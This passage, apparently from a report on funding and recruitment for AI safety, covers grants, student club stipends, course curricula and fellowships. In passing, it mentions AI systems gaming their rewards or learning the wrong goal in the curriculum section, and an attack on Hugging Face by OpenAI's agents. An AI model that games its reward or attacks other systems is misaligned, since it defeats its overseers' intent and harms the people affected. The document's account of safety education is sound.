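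The collapse also changed how people in the movement felt about spending. In August 2022 Zabel had written of an "abundance of funding". By the end of 2024 Eli Rose, another Open Philanthropy grantmaker, recalled much more "free spending" at that time than in the present. With FTX gone, people seeking large grants for this work had fewer funders to ask, and Moskovitz and Tuna's money mattered even more.

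Smaller funds have kept some variety in the funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in individuals and new projects, made over 820 grants from 2017 until it announced its closure in 2026. The grants totalled just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000. But the estimates for 2025 in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million, more than 70 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

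The bulletin forecasts nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with Coefficient Giving's share falling to a little over half. Much of the rest would come from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another. Even so, Karnofsky's claim that large private donors were neglecting the problem was much better supported in 2016 than it is now.

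### What reached the universities

Funders publish most of their grants, and Longterm Wiki keeps many copies of Open Philanthropy's grant notices, including *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The table lists a selection of grants, all from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) except the 2024 grant to Cambridge, which came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

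| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 | Research centre, for five years | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2018 | £13.3 million | Research institute | Histories of the institute |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | After December 2019 | $1,500,000 | Student fellowships, research, careers and faculty support, for two years | Longterm Wiki |
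| Student group organisers, many universities | 2022–2024 | $6,798,374 | Organisers of groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related topics | Open Philanthropy |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | May 2023 | $285,000 | Summer research fellowship for students | Longterm Wiki |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | 2023 | $114,000 | Research on making AI systems robust against attack | Open Philanthropy |
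| Global Challenges Project | After March 2023 | $441,000 | Student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology | Good Ventures |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | 2024 | $280,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ARENA, a training programme | January 2025 | About $1.04 million | Engineering skills for alignment work | Longterm Wiki |
| ERA, a fellowship organisation | 2025 | About $2.34 million | Two AI research fellowships and a conference | Longterm Wiki |
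| Kairos | 2026 | $50 million | Student groups, research training, workshops and new projects, for two years | Kairos |

The early grants on this list went mostly to university centres. Several later grants went to independent organisations that recruit students and recent graduates without a faculty's approval. A funder might understandably prefer this after the difficulties over Open Philanthropy's money at Oxford.

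The organisers' money also went to less famous universities. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists more than 100 places where it supported groups, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and MIT, but also Louisiana State University, Hanoi University of Science and Technology, and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The average was less than $70,000 per place over three years. The page does not give the amount for each university, so some may have received far more than others.

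The best-known total for this spending is "nearly half a billion dollars", from the 2023 Washington Post article that quoted Levine. Open Philanthropy had spent that much by then on developing people to work on rogue AI, and the total includes think tanks, prizes, research and YouTube channels as well as scholarships and student groups. A survey of spending on effective altruism's infrastructure gives a lower figure of $299 million, but that covers only 2021 to 2023, and the movement also works on poverty and animal welfare.

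Coefficient Giving's staff who specialise in recruiting and supporting people work within a fund that has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, according to the organisation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. The fund pays for work on all global catastrophic risks and for the effective altruism movement, but the figure excludes grants from Coefficient Giving's separate AI fund.

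Adding the three totals together could count the same money more than once, because an expense such as one student group's pizza could be in all of them. The totals also greatly overstate what students received. The $6.8 million for organisers is less than 1.5 percent of half a billion dollars, even though it includes grants made after the Washington Post's article.

### Paying students to run clubs

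The organisers' pay attracted attention out of proportion to its share of the budget. Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship in 2022. A year later, the Anchorage Daily News reported that undergraduate leaders could earn up to $80,000 a year. They could also get $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses.

Open Philanthropy's published terms offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 for full-time work, and proportionally less for part-time work. Most organisers worked 15 hours a week or less, so most students got much less than the full-time rate. Counting 40 hours as full-time, a student who worked 15 hours a week all year would have earned about $17,000 to $30,000. A further insurance payment of $14,050 was only for people who worked full-time.

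Groups commonly received between $2,000 and $40,000 a year for expenses. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, which was more selective, had a standard offer of $100,000 and also paid fellows at least $100,000 a year. Still, $17,000 is a lot of money for running a student society, which most students do for nothing.

Bergal and Zabel had foreseen some of the problems. They worried that generous pay would attract people who did not share their goals, and that it might look frivolous. Zabel thought an AI safety group could justify good pay more easily than an effective altruism group could, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs and an AI safety group does not claim to be the best possible use of money. The two offered funding to 47 of the first 78 organisers they assessed directly.

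Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reported that organisers who received stipends felt more motivated and worked more hours, and that a few could not have done the job otherwise. They also said that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Open Philanthropy therefore stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants after December 2024, but kept them for graduate students and continued to pay groups' expenses. It also handed over funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run a similar programme before 2022.

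Readers of Rose's announcement disagreed about whether this was wise. One pointed out that unpaid organising favours students whose families can support them, and suggested keeping the stipends for those in financial need. Another noted that nearly every other student society uses volunteers, and that paying organisers made it harder to recruit people by appealing to their altruism. That seems to me how a first-year student would react, though it does not resolve the worry about poorer students.

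In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, which had started the year before. Open Philanthropy said organisers needed more active support than it had been able to give. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos offered each group an initial $500, plus money for expenses under a budget that organisers would draft with a mentor's help. Only selected graduate students could receive a stipend.

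In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, one of the largest grants the funder had made for this kind of work. That is $25 million a year, compared with an average of about $2.3 million a year for the old organiser fellowship. The comparison overstates the growth in student funding, because Kairos also runs a large research training programme, holds workshops and plans to help start new organisations.

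The increase is partly because Kairos now expects quicker results. When it began, it thought its most talented recruits would take one to three years to make a useful contribution. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising, and says some have left university to start sooner.

### Whether a few donors bought a consensus

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed in 2025 that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as a supposed $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

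Weiss-Blatt is right that the money comes from few people, but it does not follow that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Sacks concludes. For most of the past decade the donors were trying to persuade elite institutions, and they turned to mass audiences only recently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The article also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors had manufactured the distrust, people would presumably be worried about existential risk, since that is what the donors paid to warn them about.

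It is also doubtful that there was any expert consensus about AI catastrophe for donors to buy. The Inquirer's April 2026 article reports that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Experts who do share the concern often didn't need the donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton was famous long before Open Philanthropy existed, and many academics at Toronto, where he taught, signed the 2023 extinction statement without a research centre to encourage them. Open Philanthropy did give Toronto a small grant of $80,000 for alignment research.

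The donors spend far less than the technology industry, as their defenders often point out, but this matters less in universities than in politics. Technology companies spend their billions on chips and data centres and do not compete to fund philosophers who study human extinction. A donor can therefore dominate a small field with a sum that would be trivial for Google, as when Open Philanthropy gave FHI the largest gift in its faculty's history. The comparison with industry spending is fairer in Washington, where political groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and others are fighting restrictions on AI.

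The donors also disclose a great deal, which people running a plot would not usually do. Anyone can look up the grants to Stanford or Cambridge. But *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could count only Coefficient Giving's public grants and did not know how much it gave privately. Bergal and Zabel said that their estimates of cost-effectiveness were difficult to share, partly because some of the information was sensitive. A public database also does little to inform a student at a club meeting whose organiser is too embarrassed to mention the stipend.

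Some recipients disagree with their donors. Paul Edwards accepted Open Philanthropy's money at Stanford and still ranked climate change above rogue AI. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million to Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. When Rose later announced the end of undergraduate stipends, Habryka replied publicly that the funder was wasting money to look frugal, and that this had "at least the hint of deception".

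Another commenter thought that Good Ventures had afterwards stopped funding Lightcone, and described a "Cold War" between the two. That would be worrying if criticism was the reason, but the commenter did not know the people involved and was guessing from their public arguments. By 2026 Moskovitz was among the donors to a new grants programme that Habryka had announced, so the quarrel did not permanently end his support for Habryka's work.

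I find it more plausible that donors influence a field by choosing who can afford to stay in it than by buying opinions. Zabel wrote that people who shared the funder's goals were more likely to stay focused and less likely to leave for better pay, which is a sensible reason to prefer them. But if every grantmaker reasons this way for ten years, the people left in the field will agree with one another more than the evidence warrants. Bergal's criteria for organisers put open-mindedness and a concern for truth first, which helps, but it is hard to judge the open-mindedness of someone you already agree with.

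In its 2026 announcement, Kairos publicly thanked Coefficient Giving, and Bergal by name, for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". A funder that also helps write an organisation's strategy has more influence than a list of grants would suggest. Student groups at many universities now depend on plans that a few people made together.

The donors have financial interests too. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law were among its founders. Opponents of regulation say the movement promotes rules that would favour Anthropic over its competitors. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is worried about AI himself, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. Tallinn's stated priorities count against both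 suspicions in his case, because they include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, all of which could cost Anthropic money.

Comparing researchers' views before and after they were funded would give better evidence of undue influence. If researchers rated the danger much higher once they had a grant, while similar researchers with other funding did not, the money would be the most likely explanation. It would also be strong evidence if a donor could change a paper before publication, or dropped a researcher for an unwelcome result. The grants databases are little help with any of this because they list only successful applications.

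The end of undergraduate stipends was a rough test of whether students took part for the money. Kairos says its programme for group organisers has grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100, and applications to its research training programme rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants mentioned recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The groups evidently did not depend on stipends, although they still had money for food, rooms and retreats, and students might reasonably hope for a job at the end.

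The next donors may be people who work at the AI companies. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, estimates that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could have well over $100 billion to give away if the companies go public at high enough prices. Over 1,200 of these employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the White House to slow their companies down, so they may well want to pay for criticism of their employers. But much of their money would come from those companies' success, so a university researcher who accepted it would have the same conflict of interest that critics now see in Moskovitz and Tallinn.

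## How student groups recruit and teach

Most undergraduates who benefited from Open Philanthropy's student funding did so through student-run clubs, which provided pizza, books and a meeting room. Stanford AI Alignment is one of the best documented of these. Its founder, Gabriel Mukobi, published a detailed plan before it opened, and the Anchorage Daily News reported on its first year.

### A year at Stanford AI Alignment

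Mukobi, a computer science student, became interested in AI risk through Stanford's effective altruism club. He had mainly been concerned with animal welfare, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI might wipe out humanity. By 2022 AI systems were improving so quickly that the warnings seemed more plausible to him.

The effective altruism club was already holding events about AI. Emails about a speaker on alignment brought in students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the club's introductory course on effective altruism and decided not to apply. But some members felt at times that the club was only about AI. Mukobi writes in *The Tree of Life* that the organisers decided in spring 2022 to start a separate group, which could approach students "without the direct EA association".

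Mukobi drew his plan as a tree. The soil was the whole student body, which the group would reach through mailing lists, lectures and other clubs. The roots were reading groups, where students would find out whether the subject suited them. The trunk was a smaller set of "Core Members", and the branches were professionals and former members who would come back to give advice and share job openings. Students would move up the tree as they spent more time on AI safety. He estimated that an organiser with ten hours a week could look after 16 people in reading groups and five Core Members.

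At the start of the academic year, in September 2022, an email to student mailing lists advertised a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted for course credit. Mukobi wrote that AI systems with human values could bring a world without disease or poverty, while failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". Anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction would get free boba tea. He had originally planned an hour-long meeting with food and free books, where students would watch a talk of about 20 minutes, discuss it and hear about recent research. They could join a reading group by leaving just a name and an email address. He wanted to hold the meeting early in the term, before students filled their schedules.

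Mukobi expected many people to leave the reading groups because the work did not interest them, and he did not mind. He wanted to keep those who might leave because they were busy or bored, or because they felt they did not belong. Organisers would send reminders a day or two before each meeting and ask members to write a question about the readings next to their names in a spreadsheet the whole group could see.

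Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become Core Members. They would have regular one-to-one meetings with someone more experienced, invitation-only retreats, and a weekly working session where they told the others what they planned to get done. They would also start their own research, such as a safety experiment or a policy study, or help run the group. Mukobi wrote that "we are going to do everything we can" to get them a job in the field.

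In March 2023, after Yoshua Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause, Mukobi emailed the mailing lists again. He wrote that everyone was starting to notice some of the consequences of AI, and linked each word to a different article, post or video. The group was then on its second round of seminars, and about 100 students had completed a seminar by that summer.

In June 2023 Mukobi added a note to his plan saying that the first year had been "quite successful", but that the group had departed significantly from parts of the plan. It is therefore better evidence of what the organisers wanted than of what every student at Stanford experienced.

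The same caution applies to Mukobi's remark about avoiding "unaligned" professors, which became the best-known line in the plan. The newspaper left out that the group would still ask such professors for a few minutes at the start of their lectures, and that it would keep its distance only until it had a more solid reputation. He understandably feared that hostile academics could damage a new club, but a professor who thinks the concern is mistaken may also be the person best able to tell a beginner which claims about machine learning are wrong. Other organisers came to regret keeping their distance. When organisers from 13 groups pooled their experience in 2024, they were confident that most large groups were doing too little to reach faculty.

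### The course that the groups share

Mukobi planned to use a ready-made course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. The course began at Cambridge as an attempt to fix a struggling reading group. In *How educational courses help build fields*, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which later ran the course, recalls that newcomers would come to discuss technical papers, fail to follow and not return. The regulars had to keep explaining the same basic ideas.

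Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's other founder, worked with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, on a course to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic disrupted plans for a larger course in Cambridge, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round.

Ngo set out the format in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The organisers put participants with similar knowledge into groups of four to six. Each group met for 90 minutes a week, with a facilitator leading the discussion, and participants finished with a project of their own. Facilitators received $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

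Student groups have since made their own versions. The table compares Ngo's 2021 topics with those in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), in the order students take them.

| Ngo's course, 2021 | MIT group's course, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning (self-paced) |
| Artificial general intelligence | Transformative AI and its current trajectory |
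| Goals and misalignment | Outer alignment |
| Threat models and types of solutions | Inner alignment |
| Learning from humans | Threat models |
| Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Control and scalable oversight |
| Other paradigms for safety work | Interpretability and evaluations |
| AI governance | AI governance and liability |
| Projects | Research and careers in safety |

Outer alignment means rewarding a system for the right thing. Developers failed to do this when they rewarded a robot for the height of a Lego brick. Inner alignment means making sure the system learns the intended goal from that reward. In one failure, an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise work too complex for them to check directly, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

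The two lists are similar, but the MIT course covers particular dangers and laws more fully. Its session on threats includes bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, and its session on governance includes liability law and American export controls on China. This probably makes the course easier to follow for students who have no patience for thought experiments.

A later version of Ngo's curriculum, replaced in 2023, shows what participants did in a typical week. In the week on goals, they read for about an hour and a half. They began with cases of systems that had gamed their rewards, then read about experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal, followed by Nick Bostrom's chapter on instrumental convergence and a paper by Ngo. One exercise was to design a small experiment to show an agent learning the wrong goal. In the meeting, they might discuss how a chess program's "goal" of winning differs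 from a human goal.

The course left some room for doubt. In the first week, participants discussed how the prediction that AGI will transform the world might be wrong, and they could write a critique of one of the readings as their final project. But none of the core readings rejected the concern as a whole, and none came from AI ethics. The optional readings included long disputes between people who shared most of the premises. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve.

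One participant in an early round had noticed a gap of this kind. Before the course, they had assumed that any superintelligent AI would pursue goals, and they learned from one of the readings that this was open to question. When Ngo made a different reading on that question optional in 2021, the participant pointed out that the week's required readings now assumed such an AI would have goals. Ngo agreed and added part of Joe Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI. That was a good response, although Carlsmith's paper is itself one of the leading arguments for concern. In the later version, Ngo made that reading optional too.

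BlueDot, which Erwan and his colleague founded in 2022, took the course far beyond universities. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) says the organization had trained about 5,000 people, including those who took its AI policy and biosecurity courses. BlueDot now claims more than 10,000 alumni. Its current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project.

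### Harvard, MIT and Buenos Aires

In autumn 2022, Harvard and MIT students interested in alignment went from one weekly reading group of about 15 people to two large organisations. More than 230 people applied for their introductory course, and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

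The student groups advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends directly. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important, so a student who enjoyed mathematics could join without first committing to a career preventing AI catastrophe.

The Harvard and MIT organisers also set aside time for reading during meetings, because many students do not finish readings at home. They made the meetings longer, provided food and handed out printed copies. They thought that people understood more and had better discussions as a result. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* offers other universities the version they settled on, which has eight two-hour meetings. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's subject, and most were doctoral students.

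Few student clubs would have the time and money to copy all of this. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, and several spent most of their time on it. The Harvard group had an office, and the two groups held retreats attended by a total of 85 people, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy.

Even so, MIT lost many more participants than Harvard did. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* suggests possible reasons, including a late start, the lack of an office and fewer friends taking part together. The organisers also admitted that they had scheduled the new research on interpretability too late in the course. Many participants liked it best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left.

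The group at the University of Buenos Aires had help from the start from a faculty member, the kind of person Mukobi was wary of approaching. The faculty member liked the idea, emailed students on the founders' behalf, vouched for them and attended most of the sessions. The founders also presented a paper at an AI reading club and handed out flyers at lectures. They found that most people did the reading but almost nobody did the exercises, so they split attendees into two groups at the start of each meeting. Those who had prepared went straight to open questions, while the others heard a summary.

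At first, the Buenos Aires founders presented the course as an exploration of how AI might change society and left the more alarming possibilities to the readings. One regular participant, a physics professor, came to learn how to reduce bias in her research and discovered that the subject was much wider. This approach introduces people gently to a frightening idea, but it gives them less chance to decide in advance whether they want a course on it. Stanford's email was dramatic, but it mentioned extinction at the beginning.

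### How many groups there are

The Anchorage Daily News counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in mid-2023, nearly all of them less than 18 months old. By 2024 organisers put the worldwide number at about 70. Kairos's Pathfinder programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a campaign to start new groups, reported that 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group.

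These numbers all suggest growth, but they cannot be combined into a single trend because they measure different things. The Pathfinder number is a count of people, several of whom may run the same club. Part of its rise must come from the groups that Kairos took over from Open Philanthropy. Pathfinder accepts students from anywhere in the world, but the count of 37 covers only the top 100 American institutions. None of the numbers measures how many students attend, so a club with three members counts the same as one with 130 people in its introductory course.

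The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, is looking for students to start groups at 36 named institutions. They include private universities such as Duke, Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins, public ones such as Ohio State and Texas A&M, the historically Black institutions Howard and Spelman, and small colleges such as Williams and Swarthmore. Jason Chin, who founded the group at the University of Virginia, leads the campaign with Thomas Rodskog, who founded one at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

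Chin and Rodskog believe many students could run a good group but have never thought of it or are put off by the demands. A founder has to speak in public and become known as "the AI safety person" on campus, often alone, and the students best suited to this tend to be busy already. The campaign offers potential founders a 20-minute call, advice and experienced organisers who will do some of the early work. It asks readers to recommend people even if they doubt those people will agree.

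The campaign justifies this effort by citing a 2023 survey of people who work on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. In Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, student groups received only a small share of the credit for such careers. Both findings may be right, because the groups could have influenced many people but each only slightly.

The list of target schools also suggests that some groups do not last. It includes New York University, which the Anchorage Daily News named in 2023 as a campus with a group, and the University of Southern California, where a student reported helping to start one in autumn 2022. Either those groups had closed by 2026 or the campaign did not think they were active enough to count. Organisers elsewhere say that finding successors to students who graduate is a significant problem.

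If the number of universities with groups rises sharply in the next year or two, it will be harder to tell how much of the increase came from students' own interest. Mukobi started his club because he was already worried about AI. A student who starts one after a recruiter's call may become just as committed, but the new club will be weaker evidence that concern was spreading on that campus on its own.

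### Separating from effective altruism

Many of the early groups grew out of effective altruism clubs and shared people with them. At Stanford, Mukobi was co-president of both the effective altruism club and the alignment group. He argued for separating them because students could do useful work on alignment without an effective altruist outlook, and the movement would put some students off. His argument became stronger in the alignment group's first year, when FTX collapsed and Bostrom's old email became public.

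Organisers still disagreed about how far apart the clubs should be. About 15 of them voted on such questions at a workshop in 2024. Nine opposed joint social events with effective altruism clubs, while three or four thought these were fine. The voters were much less sure that clubs should actively distance themselves from the movement. Some ran both kinds of club and thought each could help motivate the other's members.

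Their funding has separated too, and Kairos admits only groups that focus on AI safety or policy to Pathfinder. Under the terms for a later round, which Topaz posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups could also specialise in AI security or the welfare of AI systems. Organisers needed a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to explain the main risks to a beginner. The terms did not require any interest in effective altruism, although posting them on that forum shows that Kairos still expected to find applicants there.

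Group names have also changed. Mukobi chose "alignment" partly to avoid confusion with the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a research centre. The University of Virginia club is the Virginia AI Security Initiative in its website's title and footer, but still the Virginia AI Safety Initiative in the site's description. Both names have the initials VAISI, so the club could change the word without needing a new web address. The British government likewise renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

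"Security" may sound more practical to a student who hopes to work in government, but the club has not dropped its original concern. On its home page, it warns that advanced AI could bring "existential risks" and may arrive sooner than people expect. It invited students to attend an interest meeting with dinner on 26 August 2026 and to apply for introductory courses on AI safety and AI policy. Recruitment at Stanford in 2022 was mostly similar, with boba instead of dinner.

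### Objections to how the groups recruit

Critics have focused more on what the groups leave out than on what they say. Mukobi's September email did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, though he had founded the group from within an effective altruism club. He could reply that students need neither to worry about AI, and the email was clear about extinction. But a new member might reasonably want to know who designed the programme and who was paying for it, especially if the organisers would later give that member career advice. The group could easily have included this on the sign-up form.

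Organisers have considered how honest their advertising should be. At the 2024 workshop, nine participants agreed that groups should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, and hardly anyone disagreed. But eight voted against the statement that groups should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, including being "doomy", and only three or four voted for it. The statement combined truthfulness with tone, so some of the eight may have objected only to sounding gloomy. Even then, a student could join a group without learning how pessimistic its leaders were.

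Complaints about paid student leaders are much weaker now that the stipends for new undergraduates have ended. Social pressure is harder to deal with, because it comes from the same things that make a club enjoyable. Friends invite one another, eat together and go on retreats, and the keenest get access to people at well-known companies. At Stanford, Mukobi's plan added public promises about work and a membership that organisers could grant or withhold. Someone who has made most of their friends this way may find it awkward to say they no longer find the argument convincing.

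An organiser of another course describes a milder form of this in *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*. Participants often stayed with people they already knew and became less willing to share views they were unsure of. The organiser regretted not doing more to make people comfortable with being wrong, and thought a pizza evening at the start would have helped.

When a reporter told Mukobi that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern. At Harvard and MIT, more than half of those who enrolled stopped coming before the term ended. People evidently found it easy to leave, which weakens the harshest version of the charge. The pressure is likely greater on the smaller number who stay, and attendance figures provide little information about them.

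The narrowness of the readings is a stronger objection, because organisers could easily fix it and mostly have not. The BlueDot co-founder writes in *How educational courses help build fields* that a good course helps "to get everyone singing from the same hymn sheet", and also argues that shared readings make a field easier to criticise, since outsiders can see what its members believe. That is a benefit, but participants are best placed to criticise the field, and they would do it better if they had read some of its critics.

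An organiser at the University of Southern California reported in 2022 that many members were still not convinced that AGI threatened humanity's existence this century. This suggests that students can take such a course and keep their own opinions. But the organiser responded by planning more discussion of the case for concern, and mentioned no plan to add a case against it.

Some people within the movement worried that students who learned how powerful AI could become might decide to build it. Mukobi answered that his group would select for people who cared about safety. He added that even producing as many builders as safety researchers would be good, because companies already employed so many builders that one more would make little difference. His answer depends on telling the two kinds of work apart, which is difficult when the companies that build the most advanced AI also employ many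 of the safety researchers.

Courses taught by academics may offer a wider view. *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department* (2023) describes a course that combined safety readings with philosophy and the social study of technology to avoid copying the standard curriculum, though its designer still planned to recommend that curriculum to students near the end. At Harvard, the computer scientist Boaz Barak teaches an AI safety course that attracts members of the student group. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explain why they enrolled. Jay, who helps run the group, liked Barak's "refreshing takes" and hoped to learn about dangers he might have overlooked.

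## How students move from a group into a career

An introductory course on AI safety teaches students the case for concern, but few who finish it know how to find work in the field. Several organisations try to help them. A student might talk to a career adviser, spend a few days at a workshop, do part-time research with a mentor, and then win a place on a full-time fellowship that leads to a job.

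### Advice, workshops and a first project

Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was fairly sure he would go into finance when he had a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. He thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". The call persuaded him that he could learn more about the work without deciding whether to spend his life on it, and 80,000 Hours introduced him to people in the field. He later nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving tells his story and several others in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She says she cherry-picked them to some extent, so they don't show how such careers usually start.

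The Global Challenges Project runs short workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology. Kairos took it over in 2026 and expected to hold six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. Kairos knows of no better way than these workshops to move people who have already heard the arguments into full-time work on these risks.

Part of the effect is social. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, went to a similar workshop in 2022 and found the resources spent on each guest "kind of absurd". He took this as a sign that the subject was worth his time in particular. He still used his own judgement, and left persuaded that AI safety was a big deal but less convinced by theoretical work on alignment. But an expensive workshop is not evidence about AI, and a 20-year-old may find it hard to judge the arguments separately from the money spent on presenting them.

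SPAR, which Kairos also runs, lets people do research remotely with a mentor, so students can fit it around a degree. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people from 6,000 applications in its latest round of 2026. It has kept the cost of each place low, partly by limiting spending on computing, and now plans to hire research managers to help inexperienced mentors. A project lets students find out whether they like research without a large commitment, and gives them work to show when they apply to more selective programmes.

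### Full-time fellowships and what they pay

The largest of those programmes is MATS. Full-time Stanford students started it, and it was once called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It places fellows with mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic and from non-profits such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS (2026) offered $6,400 a month for 12 weeks (about $17,700), plus housing, meals and travel. The autumn 2026 fellowship paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks.

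MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to making AI safe, and wanting to work in AI is not enough. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to an unsigned MATS analysis. A language model screened out the weakest applicants and helped score the rest. About 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants.

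MATS based half of an applicant's score for experimental research on research skills, 35 percent on programming and mathematics, and 15 percent on soft skills. It reduced the research mark by 40 percent if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentor's subject. An applicant with 80 out of 100 for research, 70 for programming and mathematics, and 60 for soft skills would score 73.5 with directly relevant experience. If their research had been equally good but in marine biology, they would score 57.5. This is sensible for a fellowship that lasts only a few months, but it favours students whose university already had an AI safety group where they could get relevant experience.

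ERA and Pivotal run smaller research fellowships. In ERA's evaluation of its 2023 summer programme in Cambridge, many fellows rated their contacts with one another among the most important parts of the programme. Pivotal recruited Matthew Khoriaty, who told Marketplace in autumn 2026 that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year. The fellowship paid a third as much. He said he took it because he thought the world was in danger and wanted to help.

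The financial sacrifice may not last. Kairos recently advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000 a year, rising to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, about what Amazon had offered Khoriaty. Its senior jobs there pay up to $270,000. Few students can count on getting one of these jobs, but those who do no longer have to give up a comfortable life.

Most fellows do not seem to move through a series of fellowships. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Only 12 percent had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, although people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn pages. Another 11 percent did one afterwards. That figure was 20 percent at ERA and 7 percent at MATS, so ERA seems to serve more often as a stepping stone. Clay considered doing a further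 fellowship inefficient, but a reader suggested that some people need six months to change careers instead of three.

### Where participants end up

Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants in its programmes who now had full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations, and staff checked each result by hand. They found about 80. Kairos believes its programmes were the main reason for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had dealt with no other organisation of this kind. But it did not publish the total number of participants beside this figure, so readers cannot tell from it what share of participants went on to such jobs.

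The fellowships report much higher rates, as one would expect from programmes that choose people who are already close to a job.

| Who counted | Whom they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos | Past participants in all its programmes | About 80 people in full-time roles |
| MATS | 36 fellows on a 2024 extension | 61 percent in full-time AI safety work within five months |
| MATS, June 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80 percent working directly in AI safety or security |
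| Clay | 647 profiles from nine fellowships | About 80 percent still in AI safety |

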